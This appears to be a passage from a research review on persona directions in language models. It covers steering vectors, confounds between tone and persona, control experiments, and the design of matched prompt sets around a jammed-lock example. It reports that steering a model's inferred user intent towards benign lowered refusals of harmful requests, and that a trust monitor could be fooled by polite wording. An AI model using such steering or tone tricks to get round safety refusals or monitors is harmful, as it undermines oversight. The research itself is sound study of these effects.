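The size of Devbunova's effect doesn't carry over to persona prompts, because the result concerns lettered options and fixed templates, which few of them contain. The lack of a formality effect is also little evidence about expertise, since formal or technical wording is a real cue to expertise but not to being tested. Politeness may matter more for trust than for expertise or being tested.

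Kwon's result is the most encouraging for research on personas, since working out what a sender wants means inferring something about the user. It shows that small open-weight models can represent something about the person that word counts don't capture, which the dashboard's conversations could not show. The shared endings and left-out phrasings also come close to the kind of test Garg calls for. But a model may represent trustworthiness less cleanly or not at all, because it is a lasting trait that some users try to fake, while wanting praise for a birdhouse is a passing wish that the sender has every reason to make clear.

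The warmth experiment comes closest to testing the trust example, with mixed results. A trust direction that behaved like Kwon's intent probe in Llama would be nearly perfect on users who write equally warmly, but right 63% of the time when their tone differed from that of the training prompts.

Kwon's steering results are a further reason for caution. At the layer where the probe worked best, adding the difference in means did not make the model respect the sender's intent and tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Adding a classifier's direction at a later layer did work. Kwon changed the layer and the method together, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible. It does show that a model can represent a user's intent clearly while the difference in means, the usual way to compute a persona direction, fails to control the behaviour that should follow from that intent.

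## Steering experiments and what their controls rule out

A vector can also change the output strongly without representing the user, which is the opposite of Kwon's steering failure. If adding a trust vector makes a model refuse less often, something in that vector affects refusal, but it could be politeness rather than trust.

The hypothetical trust direction from the opening section has a component of 1 along the persona vector and 2.1 along the politeness vector. If a unit of either lowers refusals by the same amount, politeness produces 2.1 / 3.1, or 68%, of the steering effect. Adding the direction would still produce that 68% if trust had no influence on refusal, so a researcher could not tell from the refusal rate alone whether trust contributed.

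A vector can also affect refusal without changing what the model infers about anyone. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, for vectors meant to change a model's awareness of being tested. If such a vector changes both awareness and refusals, the change in awareness may have caused the change in refusals, or the vector may overlap with whatever controls refusal. Overlap is a real concern because *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for various other traits changed refusals in line with their cosine similarity to a refusal direction. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well.

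### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can never single out one steering vector as the right one. A model turns the activations at a layer into a score for every possible next token. For small changes this step is roughly linear:

change in scores ≈ strength × J**v**

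Here **v** is the steering vector, and the matrix J gives the change in each score per unit of change in each activation. If J**n** = 0 for some nonzero vector **n**, then **v** plus any multiple of **n** has the same effect on the scores as **v**.

Suppose a score depends only on the sum of two activation numbers. Adding the vector (1, 0) to the activations then has the same effect on the score as adding (0, 1), even though the two vectors are at right angles. If the first stood for trust and the second for politeness, a researcher could not tell from the score which one had been added.

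The proof holds only where the linear approximation holds, and only if J has such directions. To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random vector at right angles to each one and used classifiers to score the trait in the outputs. The scores changed by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect.

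They also built each vector a second way, using the direction along which the activations varied most. Cosine similarities between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the two versions' effects differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations.

These tests are weaker than the proof. The random vectors in the first test had length 1, which may be small next to the steering vector. When Venkatesh and Kurapath used random vectors as long as the steering vector, the outputs changed a great deal. For politeness in Qwen, steering moved the next-token scores by a distance of 53.1, and adding the random vector moved them by another 53.0. Comparing the two versions would also give this result if neither version changed the trait much.

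The evidence still supports the more modest conclusion that quite different vectors can produce the same result on a single measure. This applies directly to personas, because researchers often steer a model and then record only one measure, such as the refusal rate. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this limits what researchers can learn about the model from a steering vector, not how well the vector controls the model's behavior.

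*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) includes a proof that different mixtures of concepts can give the same difference vector, so researchers can't tell from the vector alone which mixture produced it. They also need to know what varied in the prompts, or to compare the vector's effect with the effects of other vectors.

### The expertise vector

Fuentes and Mueller tested their expertise vector on 2,000 professional questions from 20 occupations. They measured the reading level of the replies by averaging two standard formulas, both of which use words per sentence. One also uses syllables per word, and the other also uses the share of words that a fourth-grade pupil would not know. Adding the vector raised the reading level in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, by an amount that varied by occupation.

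A model that thinks it is talking to an expert would plausibly write this way, but a formality vector would probably raise the reading-level score too, because the score measures style. Rewording alone changed it when Fuentes and Mueller checked the formulas on 64 documents, each rewritten for three levels of English learner. The average score rose from 8.80 to 9.99 to 10.69.

The expert sentences also sound more confident than the novice ones. Expertise, formality and confidence could each explain the steering result.

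Fuentes and Mueller also steered strongly. To raise the reading level, they added five times the difference between the expert and novice averages, which is probably more than any ordinary message would produce. When they changed the user's stated race or gender, the expertise score shifted in some models, but the reading level mostly stayed the same. The score may therefore matter less in ordinary conversations than the steering suggests.

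Their second experiment avoids the problem of style because the model could answer only "Yes" or "No". The model judged 111 résumés for an IT job, each with names suggesting different races and genders. The table shows the share of candidates each model would hire.

| Model | Expertise vector subtracted | No steering | Expertise vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
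| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

An effect on hiring is better evidence than an effect on reading level that a vector encodes expertise. But a vector that made the model view everyone more favourably, or made "Yes" more likely, would have the same effect on hiring.

Vectors for other good qualities also changed hiring. In Llama, adding a collaboration or adaptability vector raised the hiring rate to 100%, and subtracting them lowered it to 85.4% and 88.5%, respectively. Subtracting the expertise vector had a larger effect, but the vectors may differ in length, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise matters more.

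Most of the vectors for job-related qualities, including expertise, creativity and motivation, closely resembled each other. The vector for experience was an exception, even though experience is closer in meaning to expertise than creativity or motivation is. A shared favourable impression of the person could explain why the others were so similar.

Llama's expertise scores also did not match its decisions. Rejected candidates often scored higher than accepted ones, even though subtracting the vector sharply reduced hiring. The vector could therefore control the decision without tracking how the model normally made it. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a more extreme mismatch, in which vectors detect a concept well but suppress it when added.

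Fuentes and Mueller also built a vector specifically for hiring, from pairs of relevant and irrelevant résumés. It moved Llama's hiring rate between 2.7% and 100%. But they chose the layer and token position where adding the vector most favoured "Yes" over "No", so its effect on the answer partly reflects that choice.

The best evidence against tone as the explanation comes from reading the expertise score rather than from steering. The score rose when a user's profession fitted the question, as the opening section described, and it was higher for users who called themselves adults than for those who called themselves children.

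These results indicate that the vector contains some information about expertise. They don't show that this information caused the steering effects, because steering adds the whole vector. The expertise part could explain why a relevant profession raises the score, while a separate formality part raises the reading level. Steering with a vector computed from the profession sentences would be a better test, since those sentences have the same tone. A comparison with sentiment and politeness vectors would also help, but Fuentes and Mueller did not run one.

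### Removing the signal of a demographic cue

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) used 50 sets of matched conversations written by GPT-4o. In the cued versions, each of the user's five turns contained a hint about race, gender or age, such as a food, hobby or cultural reference. The neutral version replaced these hints with neutral remarks. The assistant's turns stayed on the same topics, and every conversation ended with the same request for five film recommendations.

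For each pair, Yan and colleagues took the last-token activation from the cued conversation and subtracted the one from the neutral conversation. They measured the length of this difference relative to the activation for the film request alone. To choose the layers, they copied activations from the cued conversation into the neutral one and kept the ten layers where this best reproduced the cued output.

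They also measured how much the recommendations changed, both in the films' plots and in the share of films associated with the hinted group. The correlation between the internal difference and the change in plots reached 0.87 in Llama-3-8B for hints that the user was Asian. For hints that the user was Black, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across five models. Hints that the user was white had no significant effect on recommendations in any model, and the correlation for those hints was at most 0.34.

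The correlation is weak evidence of how the model represented the cue, because length measures only how much the activations changed, not in what direction. Any kind of cue should also produce some correlation, since the final request is identical and the recommendations can differ only if the activations do.

Removing the signal is a more informative test. Yan and colleagues averaged the differences for one attribute, such as race, removed the part along the conversation's other attribute, and projected the resulting direction out of the activations while the model wrote its answer. They tested 18 settings, covering three models, three pairs of attributes and two possible targets per pair. The share of films associated with the target attribute fell significantly in seven settings, and in three of those seven, films associated with the other attribute were unaffected.

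The table shows these three cases and a fourth in which the removal was not selective. Changes are in percentage points, measured at the strength that reduced the target share most.

| Model | Attributes in the conversation | Direction removed | Change in films tied to it | Change in films tied to the other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Race and gender | Gender | −16.9 | +0.4 |
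| Mistral-7B | Gender and age | Gender | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | −13.0 | −10.4 |

"Removed" is a generous description of these interventions. The formula was

new activation = **h** − α(**h**·**v**)**v**

where **h** is the activation and **v** is the attribute's direction, scaled to length 1. Setting α to 1 deletes the part of the activation along **v**. Setting it to 5, as in both Mistral cases, replaces that part with −4 times itself, and the Llama case used 2, which reverses it. With exact deletion, the target shares in the three selective cases fell by only 0.9, 0.5 and 1.7 points, and none of these changes was significant. The evidence for selectivity therefore comes from reversing a signal, which is a stronger intervention than removing it.

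Projecting out a random direction is a weak control because the activations barely extend along it, so the projection removes almost nothing. Yan and colleagues therefore repeated the control with random changes as large as the real ones. For race in Qwen's race-and-age conversations, exact deletion lowered the share of race-associated films by 6.0 points, while the matched random change raised it by 0.9. At the highest strength, even random changes altered the films' plots, so general disturbance probably accounts for part of the largest plot effects.

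This control shows that the direction matters, but the direction could still encode the topic of the cues. A user who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black culture because the model infers that the user is Black, or because it stays on the same topic. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations. Some cues were slang, such as "no cap", so formality may have varied as well.

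The experiment also tests the assumption that features add up inside a model. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the activation difference resembled a weighted sum of the differences for each cue alone. In Llama, the average weights were 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender, whereas simple addition would give 1 for each. Across models and pairs of attributes, the best weighted sum left 30% to 42% of the difference's length unexplained.

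The recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes. The additive formula is therefore a usable approximation for activations, but the size of a change in behaviour doesn't show how much of each feature a vector contains.

### A user vector trained on the model's own answers

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* describes a way to learn a user vector without writing persona sentences. The researchers first gave a model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as gender, income, intent and emotional state. They averaged the answer probabilities over several wordings and orders of the options, and treated the averages as the model's beliefs about the user.

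The method then uses two copies of the model, called the teacher and the student. The teacher reads the conversation. The student receives only a question about the user, so it has to get everything else from the user vector:

user vector = **A** × (teacher's activation at the last token)

student's new activation = student's old activation + **B** × (user vector)

The matrix **A** compresses the activation to 128 numbers, from 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and **B** writes those numbers into the student's activations. The researchers left both copies of the model unchanged and trained only **A** and **B**, so that the student's answer probabilities came close to the teacher's. They used about 50,000 training texts from real chats and a collection of adversarial prompts.

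To change a belief, the researchers took the difference between the average user vectors for two values of an attribute and added it through **B**. In Llama, this changed the model's answer about that attribute in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for an ordinary difference in means on the full activations and 13% for a random vector. This directly tests whether steering changes what the model infers about the user, which the reading-level and hiring experiments did not. But editing one belief also changed answers about the other 12 attributes in 37% of cases on average.

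The researchers then changed Llama's inference about the user's intent from adversarial to benign, without changing the harmful requests, and refusals fell substantially. Equally large changes to the inferred gender, or in random directions, lowered refusals by less than a third as much, and the gender change had no more effect than the random ones. These controls rule out that any edit of that size, or any change to the inferred user, would have lowered refusals as much.

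Tone remains a serious alternative explanation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* compared four differences between user vectors: from adversarial to benign intent, from sceptical to trusting attitudes towards AI, from low to high tolerance of AI errors, and from a hostile to a conversational style. Their mean cosine similarity was 0.91, so making the user seem benign also made the user seem friendlier.

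The researchers interpret this shared direction as one the model uses to classify users and adjust its safety behaviour. A direction that encoded friendly wording or a favourable overall impression would explain the result about as well. Gender is a poor control for either alternative, because it has no obvious connection to how hostile a message sounds.

Compressing the activations to 128 numbers wouldn't have filtered out tone, because interaction style and emotional state were among the 13 attributes the user vector had to encode. The researchers used only gender as the unrelated attribute, but they could also have tested whether changing an angry user to a neutral one affected refusals.

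The researchers added the adversarial prompts because adversarial users are rare in ordinary chats, so most examples of adversarial intent probably come from that collection. The intent vector may therefore encode the collection's typical style, or the harmfulness of its requests, as well as a judgement about the user. Keeping the request fixed during steering doesn't remove these influences, because the vector already contains whatever differed between the training examples.

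Learning from natural conversations still has an advantage over learning from stated personas. Probes trained on prompts with explicit cues, such as "I don't have much money", scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34. Part of the drop may come from the labels for the natural conversations, which were the model's own guesses. Even so, a vector built from users' self-descriptions, like the expertise vector, may not carry over to users who merely write like experts.

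### Trust and the coming reply

An informal research project on user trust addressed a different confound, the model's reply. In its first set of synthetic conversations, the assistant helped trustworthy users and refused untrustworthy ones, so a vector built from them could represent help and refusal instead of trust. The project therefore added a second set, in which the users had the same traits but the assistant refused both groups. Vectors from both sets made small Llama models refuse less often.

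The second set removes the difference between the written replies, but the probes used the activation at the end of the user's last message, which the replies can't affect because they come later. Even if the written assistant refuses everyone, the tested model may be more inclined to help the trustworthy user, and a probe could detect that inclination. A stricter control would use requests that the tested model answers the same way for both users.

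The paper leaves open whether the vector represents trust in the user or makes the model interpret any request more favorably. Tone could also contribute, because responsible and manipulative users tend to write differently, and that difference remains even when the model refuses both.

### Comparing the controls

A random vector is the easiest control to run, but it can't separate trust from politeness, because a politeness vector would probably also have a larger effect than a random one. Sentiment and politeness vectors of the same length as the persona vector would be a stricter control. If they matched its effect, the steering result would no longer be evidence for persona over tone. But a match wouldn't show that the persona vector encodes tone, since politeness might act as a cue to trust.

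Venkatesh and Kurapath built sentiment and politeness vectors but did not compare them with a vector for the user. The table covers this section's persona studies and the study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who used a preference for coffee over tea as a baseline.

| Control | Alternative it can exclude | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Any change of that size has the same effect | Yan and colleagues; *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*; the user-trust project |
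| Vector for an unrelated user attribute | Any change to the inferred user has the same effect | *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (gender); Ghandeharioun and colleagues (coffee) |
| Sentiment vector | Positive wording or a favourable impression causes the effect | None |
| Politeness vector | Courteous wording causes the effect | None |
| Fixed reply | The vector encodes the help or refusal in the training conversations | The user-trust project |

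## Building matched prompts and checking a persona direction

Matched prompts differ in persona but are as alike as possible in every surface feature. Building a persona direction from them keeps out much of the confounding that sentiment and politeness vectors would help researchers detect afterward.

Sociolinguists have used a similar method for decades, the matched-guise test, which *Aligning to What?* (2025) traces to a 1960 study by Lambert and colleagues. Listeners hear the same passage in two accents and answer questions about the speakers. Because the content is identical, any difference in the answers should reflect attitudes towards the speakers' groups. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which language models judge the writers of tweets that have the same meaning in Standard American and African American English. These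 tests change the accent or dialect while keeping the message constant. A persona prompt set also needs prompts in which the speaker changes but the style doesn't.

### A prompt set about a jammed lock

In this invented example, every prompt ends with the same harmless request. The user is either the building's locksmith or a visitor who doesn't want the owner to know. Each user's prompts are polite or blunt, formal or casual, and short or long, which gives 16 cells. The table shows prompts from five of them.

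| Cell | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Trusted, polite, formal, short | "I am the locksmith for this building, and the owner knows I'm here. I would be most grateful if you could keep your answer brief. The lock on the back door is jammed. How do I open it?" |
| Suspicious, polite, formal, short | "I am just visiting this building, and the owner mustn't know I'm here. I would be most grateful if you could keep your answer brief. The lock on the back door is jammed. How do I open it?" |
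| Trusted, blunt, formal, short | "I am the locksmith for this building, and the owner knows I'm here. You must keep your answer brief and omit all unnecessary preliminary remarks. The lock on the back door is jammed. How do I open it?" |
| Suspicious, blunt, casual, short | "I am just visiting this building, and the owner mustn't know I'm here. Keep it short, and don't go giving me a load of waffle. The lock on the back door is jammed. How do I open it?" |
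| Suspicious, polite, casual, long | "The building has four floors, and its back door opens onto a yard with two trees. I am just visiting this building, and the owner mustn't know I'm here. Thanks so much, it'd be great if you could keep it short. The lock on the back door is jammed. How do I open it?" |

Each user's identity clause is the same in every style, and each style sentence is the same for both users. Two prompts in the same style therefore differ only in the identity clause. All four style sentences ask for a short answer, because if only the blunt ones did, politeness would vary with the kind of reply the model was preparing.

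The request comes last so that researchers can read the activation at a token that is the same in every prompt. Kwon's messages all had the same ending for this reason. Fuentes and Mueller instead put the profession at the end of the message and read the activation right after it, so the score may partly reflect the particular word used for the profession.

Giving prompts the same ending doesn't remove the influence of tone, because attention carries information forward from earlier words. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a stricter version of this control to study the character a model plays. Qwen2.5-14B generated each response once, then processed the same tokens after two different system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. Nadaf condensed the differences in activations into a few directions shared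 by four subject areas, and did the same for differences in style. The persona and style directions still overlapped by 0.182 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0016 for random directions.

**Length and position.** Both identity clauses have 13 words, and all four style sentences have 12. Researchers also need to count tokens, since two 13-word clauses may have different token counts. In the long prompts, the extra detail comes before the identity clause, because putting it after would move the clause further from the final token. Yan and colleagues used conversations with several demographic cues and randomised the order of the cues so that position would not favour any of them.

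Matching length is easy to get wrong. Haq and Saldías aimed to change only what was necessary to signal a dialect, but their African American English instruction has 19 words and the standard English one has 8.

Each user needs several phrasings of the identity clause. The locksmith differs from the visitor in expertise as well as trust, and is also slightly implausible, because a locksmith should know how to open a jammed lock. Another phrasing could make both users locksmiths and change a single word, so that one says "I am a locksmith, and the owner has agreed to this" and the other says "I am a locksmith, and the owner has objected to this". Other phrasings could use a caretaker or a neighbour.

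*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) used this approach to compare scenarios about intimate partners with otherwise identical ones about people with no intimate relationship. It used 300 pairs per system. Each side of a pair took its description from a pool of four, and each description appeared about equally often so that no single word could dominate the comparison.

Researchers then need to check that the prompts have the intended styles. They can score each prompt for sentiment, politeness and formality, using classifiers unrelated to the model under study and to any model that helped write the prompts. Politeness scores should differ greatly between the polite and blunt prompts, while the two users' scores should be nearly equal within each style. The size of any remaining gap between the users matters more than its statistical significance, because even a large gap may not be significant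 when there are few prompts.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of AI agents in social-deduction games, added human review of the politeness strategy and of whether the meaning had stayed the same. Matching only features that are easy to count leaves other differences uncontrolled. For each of five personality traits, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) matched 200 pairs of sentences for length, topic and sentence structure, but not for sentiment, so the two sentences in an agreeableness pair could differ in how pleasant they sound.

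**Held-out prompts.** Suppose researchers write ten requests, such as freeing a stuck window or starting a car, and eight phrasing sets, each with its own identity clauses, style sentences and extra detail. This gives 16 × 10 × 8 = 1,280 prompts. They can build a direction from seven requests and six phrasing sets (672 prompts) and test it on the 96 prompts where both the request and the phrasing are new.

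Testing a persona direction only on new requests would be a weak test, because a direction for tone would pass it too. In Nadaf's experiment, style directions from different subject areas overlapped by 0.801, while persona directions overlapped by only 0.513.

### How length gets into a direction

There are two common ways to turn a prompt into a single activation: averaging over its tokens and taking the last one. Fuentes and Mueller averaged over tokens to build their expertise direction but used the last token to score messages. Averaging gives every token equal weight, so for an identity clause of k tokens in a prompt of n tokens,

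average = (k/n) × (average over the identity clause) + (1 − k/n) × (average over the rest)

A 15-token clause makes up 30% of a 50-token prompt but 20% of a 75-token one. If suspicious users write longer prompts, the difference in means includes a length component, even if the clauses have the same average activation for both groups of users and so does the remaining text. The first token can make this worse because in many models its activation is much larger than the others, and it has more weight in a short prompt. Researchers can leave that token out of the average.

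Using only the last token avoids this dilution, but the activation there may still reflect how much text came before it.

A length-only baseline tests whether length could explain the result. Researchers train a classifier using only the number of tokens in each prompt and the position of the identity clause. Its accuracy should be at chance.

Two sets of prompts can have the same average length and still be distinguishable by length. Suppose every trusted prompt has 50 tokens, while half the suspicious prompts have 30 and half have 70. Both averages are 50, so a logistic regression on length can't separate the two sets. But a classifier that sorts lengths into bins can separate them perfectly, because only trusted prompts have 50 tokens. Matching the whole distribution of lengths, as Devbunova did for two groups of prompts, removes this pattern.

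The baseline shows only whether length could separate the users. Researchers can test whether an existing direction responds to length by comparing its scores for short and long prompts from the same user in the same style.

### Separating the persona effect from politeness

Suppose researchers have built a trust direction from unmatched prompts and want to test it on the crossed set. They project each prompt's activation onto the direction and average the scores over formality and length. The table gives invented results.

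| | Polite | Blunt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Suspicious | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.8 | 0.8 | |

The persona effect is 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6, and the politeness effect is 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0. The direction responds to politeness more than three times as strongly as to the user.

In an unmatched test where 90% of the trusted prompts and 20% of the suspicious ones were polite, as in the opening section, the two users would average 2.9 and 0.9. Politeness would account for 1.4 of that 2.0 gap, but the whole gap could be mistaken for a strong persona effect.

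The persona effect of 0.6 also needs a margin of error. The 1,280 prompts reuse eight phrasing sets, so treating them as independent would make the margin far too small. It is better to calculate the effect separately for each set. If the eight values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.5/√8 = 0.18, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0. This direction probably encodes something about the user, but much less than it does about politeness.

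Researchers could then build a new direction from the crossed prompts. In the simple additive model, politeness would cancel out of it.

### When the persona effect depends on tone

Balancing the prompts doesn't remove an interaction, which occurs when the persona effect itself changes with politeness. These invented scores have the same row and column averages as before:

| | Polite | Blunt | Average |
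|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Suspicious | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.8 | 0.8 | |

The persona effect is again 0.6 on average, but it is 1.2 for polite users and 0 for blunt ones. A monitor using this direction could not distinguish a locksmith from an intruder if both wrote bluntly.

An interaction also affects a newly built direction. It adds a term to the opening section's formula:

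activation = baseline + s·**p** + t·**q** + s·t·**r** + noise

As before, s is 1 for a trusted user and t is 1 for a polite message. The vector **r** appears only when both are 1. If the share of polite prompts is u for both users, the **q** terms cancel and the difference in means is **p** + u·**r**. A balanced set gives **p** + 0.5·**r**, while a set that is 90% polite for both users gives **p** + 0.9·**r**. Two researchers who each match their prompts perfectly could still get different directions if their shares of polite prompts differ, so they should report the persona effect separately for each of the eight combinations of politeness, formality and length.

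Yan and colleagues found that hints about a user's race and gender interacted in Llama-3-8B's film recommendations. Hinting that the user was Black rather than white raised the share of race-associated films by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested the user was a woman, but by only 10 points when those hints suggested a man. Such effects were uncommon, and only 12 contrasts remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

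A design can look crossed without allowing this calculation. Haq and Saldías describe stated identity and dialect as independently varied, but none of their prompts combined a stated identity with African American or Singaporean English. So their data can't show whether dialect matters less when the prompt also states the user's identity.

### Further checks

The crossed scores separate persona from tone, but the direction could still reflect the reply the model is about to give. The next table lists the result expected under each interpretation.

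| Check | If it encodes tone | If it encodes the inferred user | If it encodes the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous user with a bad purpose | Scores as trusted | Scores as suspicious | Scores as suspicious only if the model is about to hold back |
| Persona stated in a neutral style | Users score alike | Users score differently | Users differ only if the replies do |
| Polite and blunt styles, no persona stated | Styles score differently | Styles score alike, unless the model infers trust from tone | Styles differ only if the replies do |
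| Direction built from polite prompts, tested on blunt ones | Does not separate users | Separates users | Separates users only if the replies differ |
| Steering with the direction | Measures of tone change most | Inferences about trust change most | Helpfulness or refusal changes most |

To make the reply column useful, researchers should include some requests that the model answers the same way for both users, such as a question about how often to oil a lock.

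The crossed set already contains polite suspicious users and blunt trusted ones, but more natural messages make the conflict between tone and trustworthiness stronger. A courteous intruder might write, "Good evening, and thank you for your patience. I'd love to be gone before the owner notices, so any help would be wonderful." An irritable locksmith might write, "Third bloody lock today. The owner's standing right here, so get on with it." If the direction tracks trust, the locksmith should score higher. In the first set of invented scores, polite suspicious users average 2.5 and blunt trusted users 1.1, so a direction that produced those scores would usually score the intruder higher.

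Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, show why researchers should test persona and style separately. They asked three models for advice about health, salaries and the law, signalling the user's race through a name, dialect, earlier conversation or explicit label. They then measured how each signal changed the answers compared with no signal.

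The changes depended more on how a prompt conveyed race than on which race it conveyed. The changes for Black and white users had an average correlation of 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, but the correlation was only 0.66 when the group was the same and the type of signal differed.

OLMo-2 never guessed from African American English that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. This suggests that style can change behaviour without any inference about the user, although a model's stated guess may not match what it represents internally. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the results for each. In their data, the direction of racial bias found using a single signal would have differed from the majority result in 32.4% of cases.

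**From one style to another.** A direction built only from polite prompts can't be based on the difference between polite and blunt prompts. If it also separates trusted from suspicious users when both are blunt, it has probably captured something other than politeness. But accuracy can be misleading, because a change in style may shift every score. In the first table of invented scores, a cut-off of 2.8 lies halfway between the averages for trusted and suspicious polite users. The same cut-off would label nearly all blunt users suspicious and be right about half the time, even though trusted blunt users still score higher on average (1.1 against 0.5). Researchers should therefore also measure how often a trusted user outscores a suspicious one. Such a shift in scores may explain part of the drop to 63% that Kwon found in Llama when the tone changed from warm to neutral.

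**Discriminant check.** A direction for trust should affect trust more than anything else. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) applied this principle in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* when choosing test prompts for 67 behaviours. Steering a behaviour had to change that behaviour's own score, and by at least 1.5 times as much as it changed the score of any other behaviour.

The first invented direction would fail a similar test on its scores, because its persona effect is 0.3 times its politeness effect. It would need a persona effect of 3.0 to reach the threshold ratio of 1.5. That threshold is arbitrary, and the ratio depends on the prompts. Making the blunt users slightly less blunt would raise it without changing the direction, so the ratio is most useful for comparing directions on the same prompts.

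To test the direction by steering, researchers could ask the model whether the user has the owner's permission and whether the user is polite, cheerful or formal. They would then compare how much adding the direction changes each answer.

Checking the cosine between the persona and politeness directions is not enough. Ong and colleagues found that the cosines between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in their effects on each other's behaviours. A direction's cosine with a refusal direction also did not predict its effect on refusal. This conflicts with *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, which found that the two are correlated.

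One reason is that side effects can be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity between the two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't predict both effects.

### Experts and laypeople

A prompt set for expertise can follow the same plan, with a stated profession as the identity clause. The user might say they are an electrician or a florist, then describe a fault in either technical words ("The kitchen breaker trips whenever the combined load exceeds its rated current") or plain ones ("The kitchen power goes off when the oven and kettle are on"). Both descriptions have 12 words, and every prompt can end with "What should I check?"

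Technical vocabulary is a cue to expertise, so researchers shouldn't match it completely across expert and novice prompts. They can match formality while varying vocabulary, because experts can write casually, as in "breaker's tripping under load again, any ideas".

If technical words are only a cue to the user's expertise, they should affect the score less once the user has stated a profession. Suppose technical vocabulary raises the score by 1.5 when the user gives no profession and by 0.4 when the user gives one. That would suggest the model uses vocabulary to infer expertise. If the increase were 1.5 in both cases, the direction would more likely encode the vocabulary itself, although the model might instead be giving little weight to the stated profession.

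Prompts with conflicting cues also help separate expertise from vocabulary. A florist might write, "The manual calls it nuisance tripping, and I have no idea what that means." This message would score high on a direction that tracks technical vocabulary and low on one that tracks expertise.

Fuentes and Mueller's profession test already matches much of this, because any technical language in a question appeared with both relevant and irrelevant professions. But they did not vary vocabulary and profession independently, so the test doesn't show how much each affects the score.

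### What matching cannot do

Some differences between prompts come from the persona itself. "The owner mustn't know I'm here" is more negative than "the owner knows I'm here", and a sentiment classifier may well detect this even if researchers match the style sentences carefully. They can weaken the link between suspicion and negative sentiment by putting trusted users in unhappy circumstances ("the owner was burgled last night") and making suspicious users cheerful ("the owner will never guess I was here"). Disapproval is harder to remove, since a purpose that nobody disapproves of isn't suspicious. It may therefore be impossible to use prompts like these to separate a direction for trust from one for disapproval of the user.

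Matching too much can also erase the persona. Suppose users never say who they are, so that tone is the only evidence of trust. In the opening section's formula with cues, the difference in means is then

direction = gap × (c·**p** + **q**)

where c is the amount of trust the model infers from politeness. Matching the prompts for politeness sets the gap to zero, which leaves no direction at all. The result would look like evidence that the model doesn't represent trust, but the researchers would have removed the only information it could use.

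The same thing can happen gradually if researchers discard the harshest suspicious prompts and the kindest trusted ones until the two groups' sentiment scores match. To check for this, they can have readers who don't know the labels rate the users' trustworthiness before and after the selection. If the average ratings on a seven-point scale move from 6.0 for trusted users and 2.0 for suspicious ones to 4.2 and 3.8, the prompts no longer describe two clearly different kinds of user.

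Closely matched prompts are also less realistic. Tonneau and colleagues point out that explicit labels isolate identity well, but people rarely describe themselves that way. More natural signals introduce other differences between prompts. Names also suggest social class, conversation histories change a prompt's length and topic, and dialect changes the wording of the request itself.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of conveying ten user personas. Conversation histories written by people led to different conclusions than names or explicit statements did, and the results suggest that very explicit statements may exaggerate how much models adapt to users. The locksmith's opening sentence is such a statement, so a direction that passes every check on the crossed set still needs a test on natural messages, in which users seldom say who they are or whether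 the owner knows.
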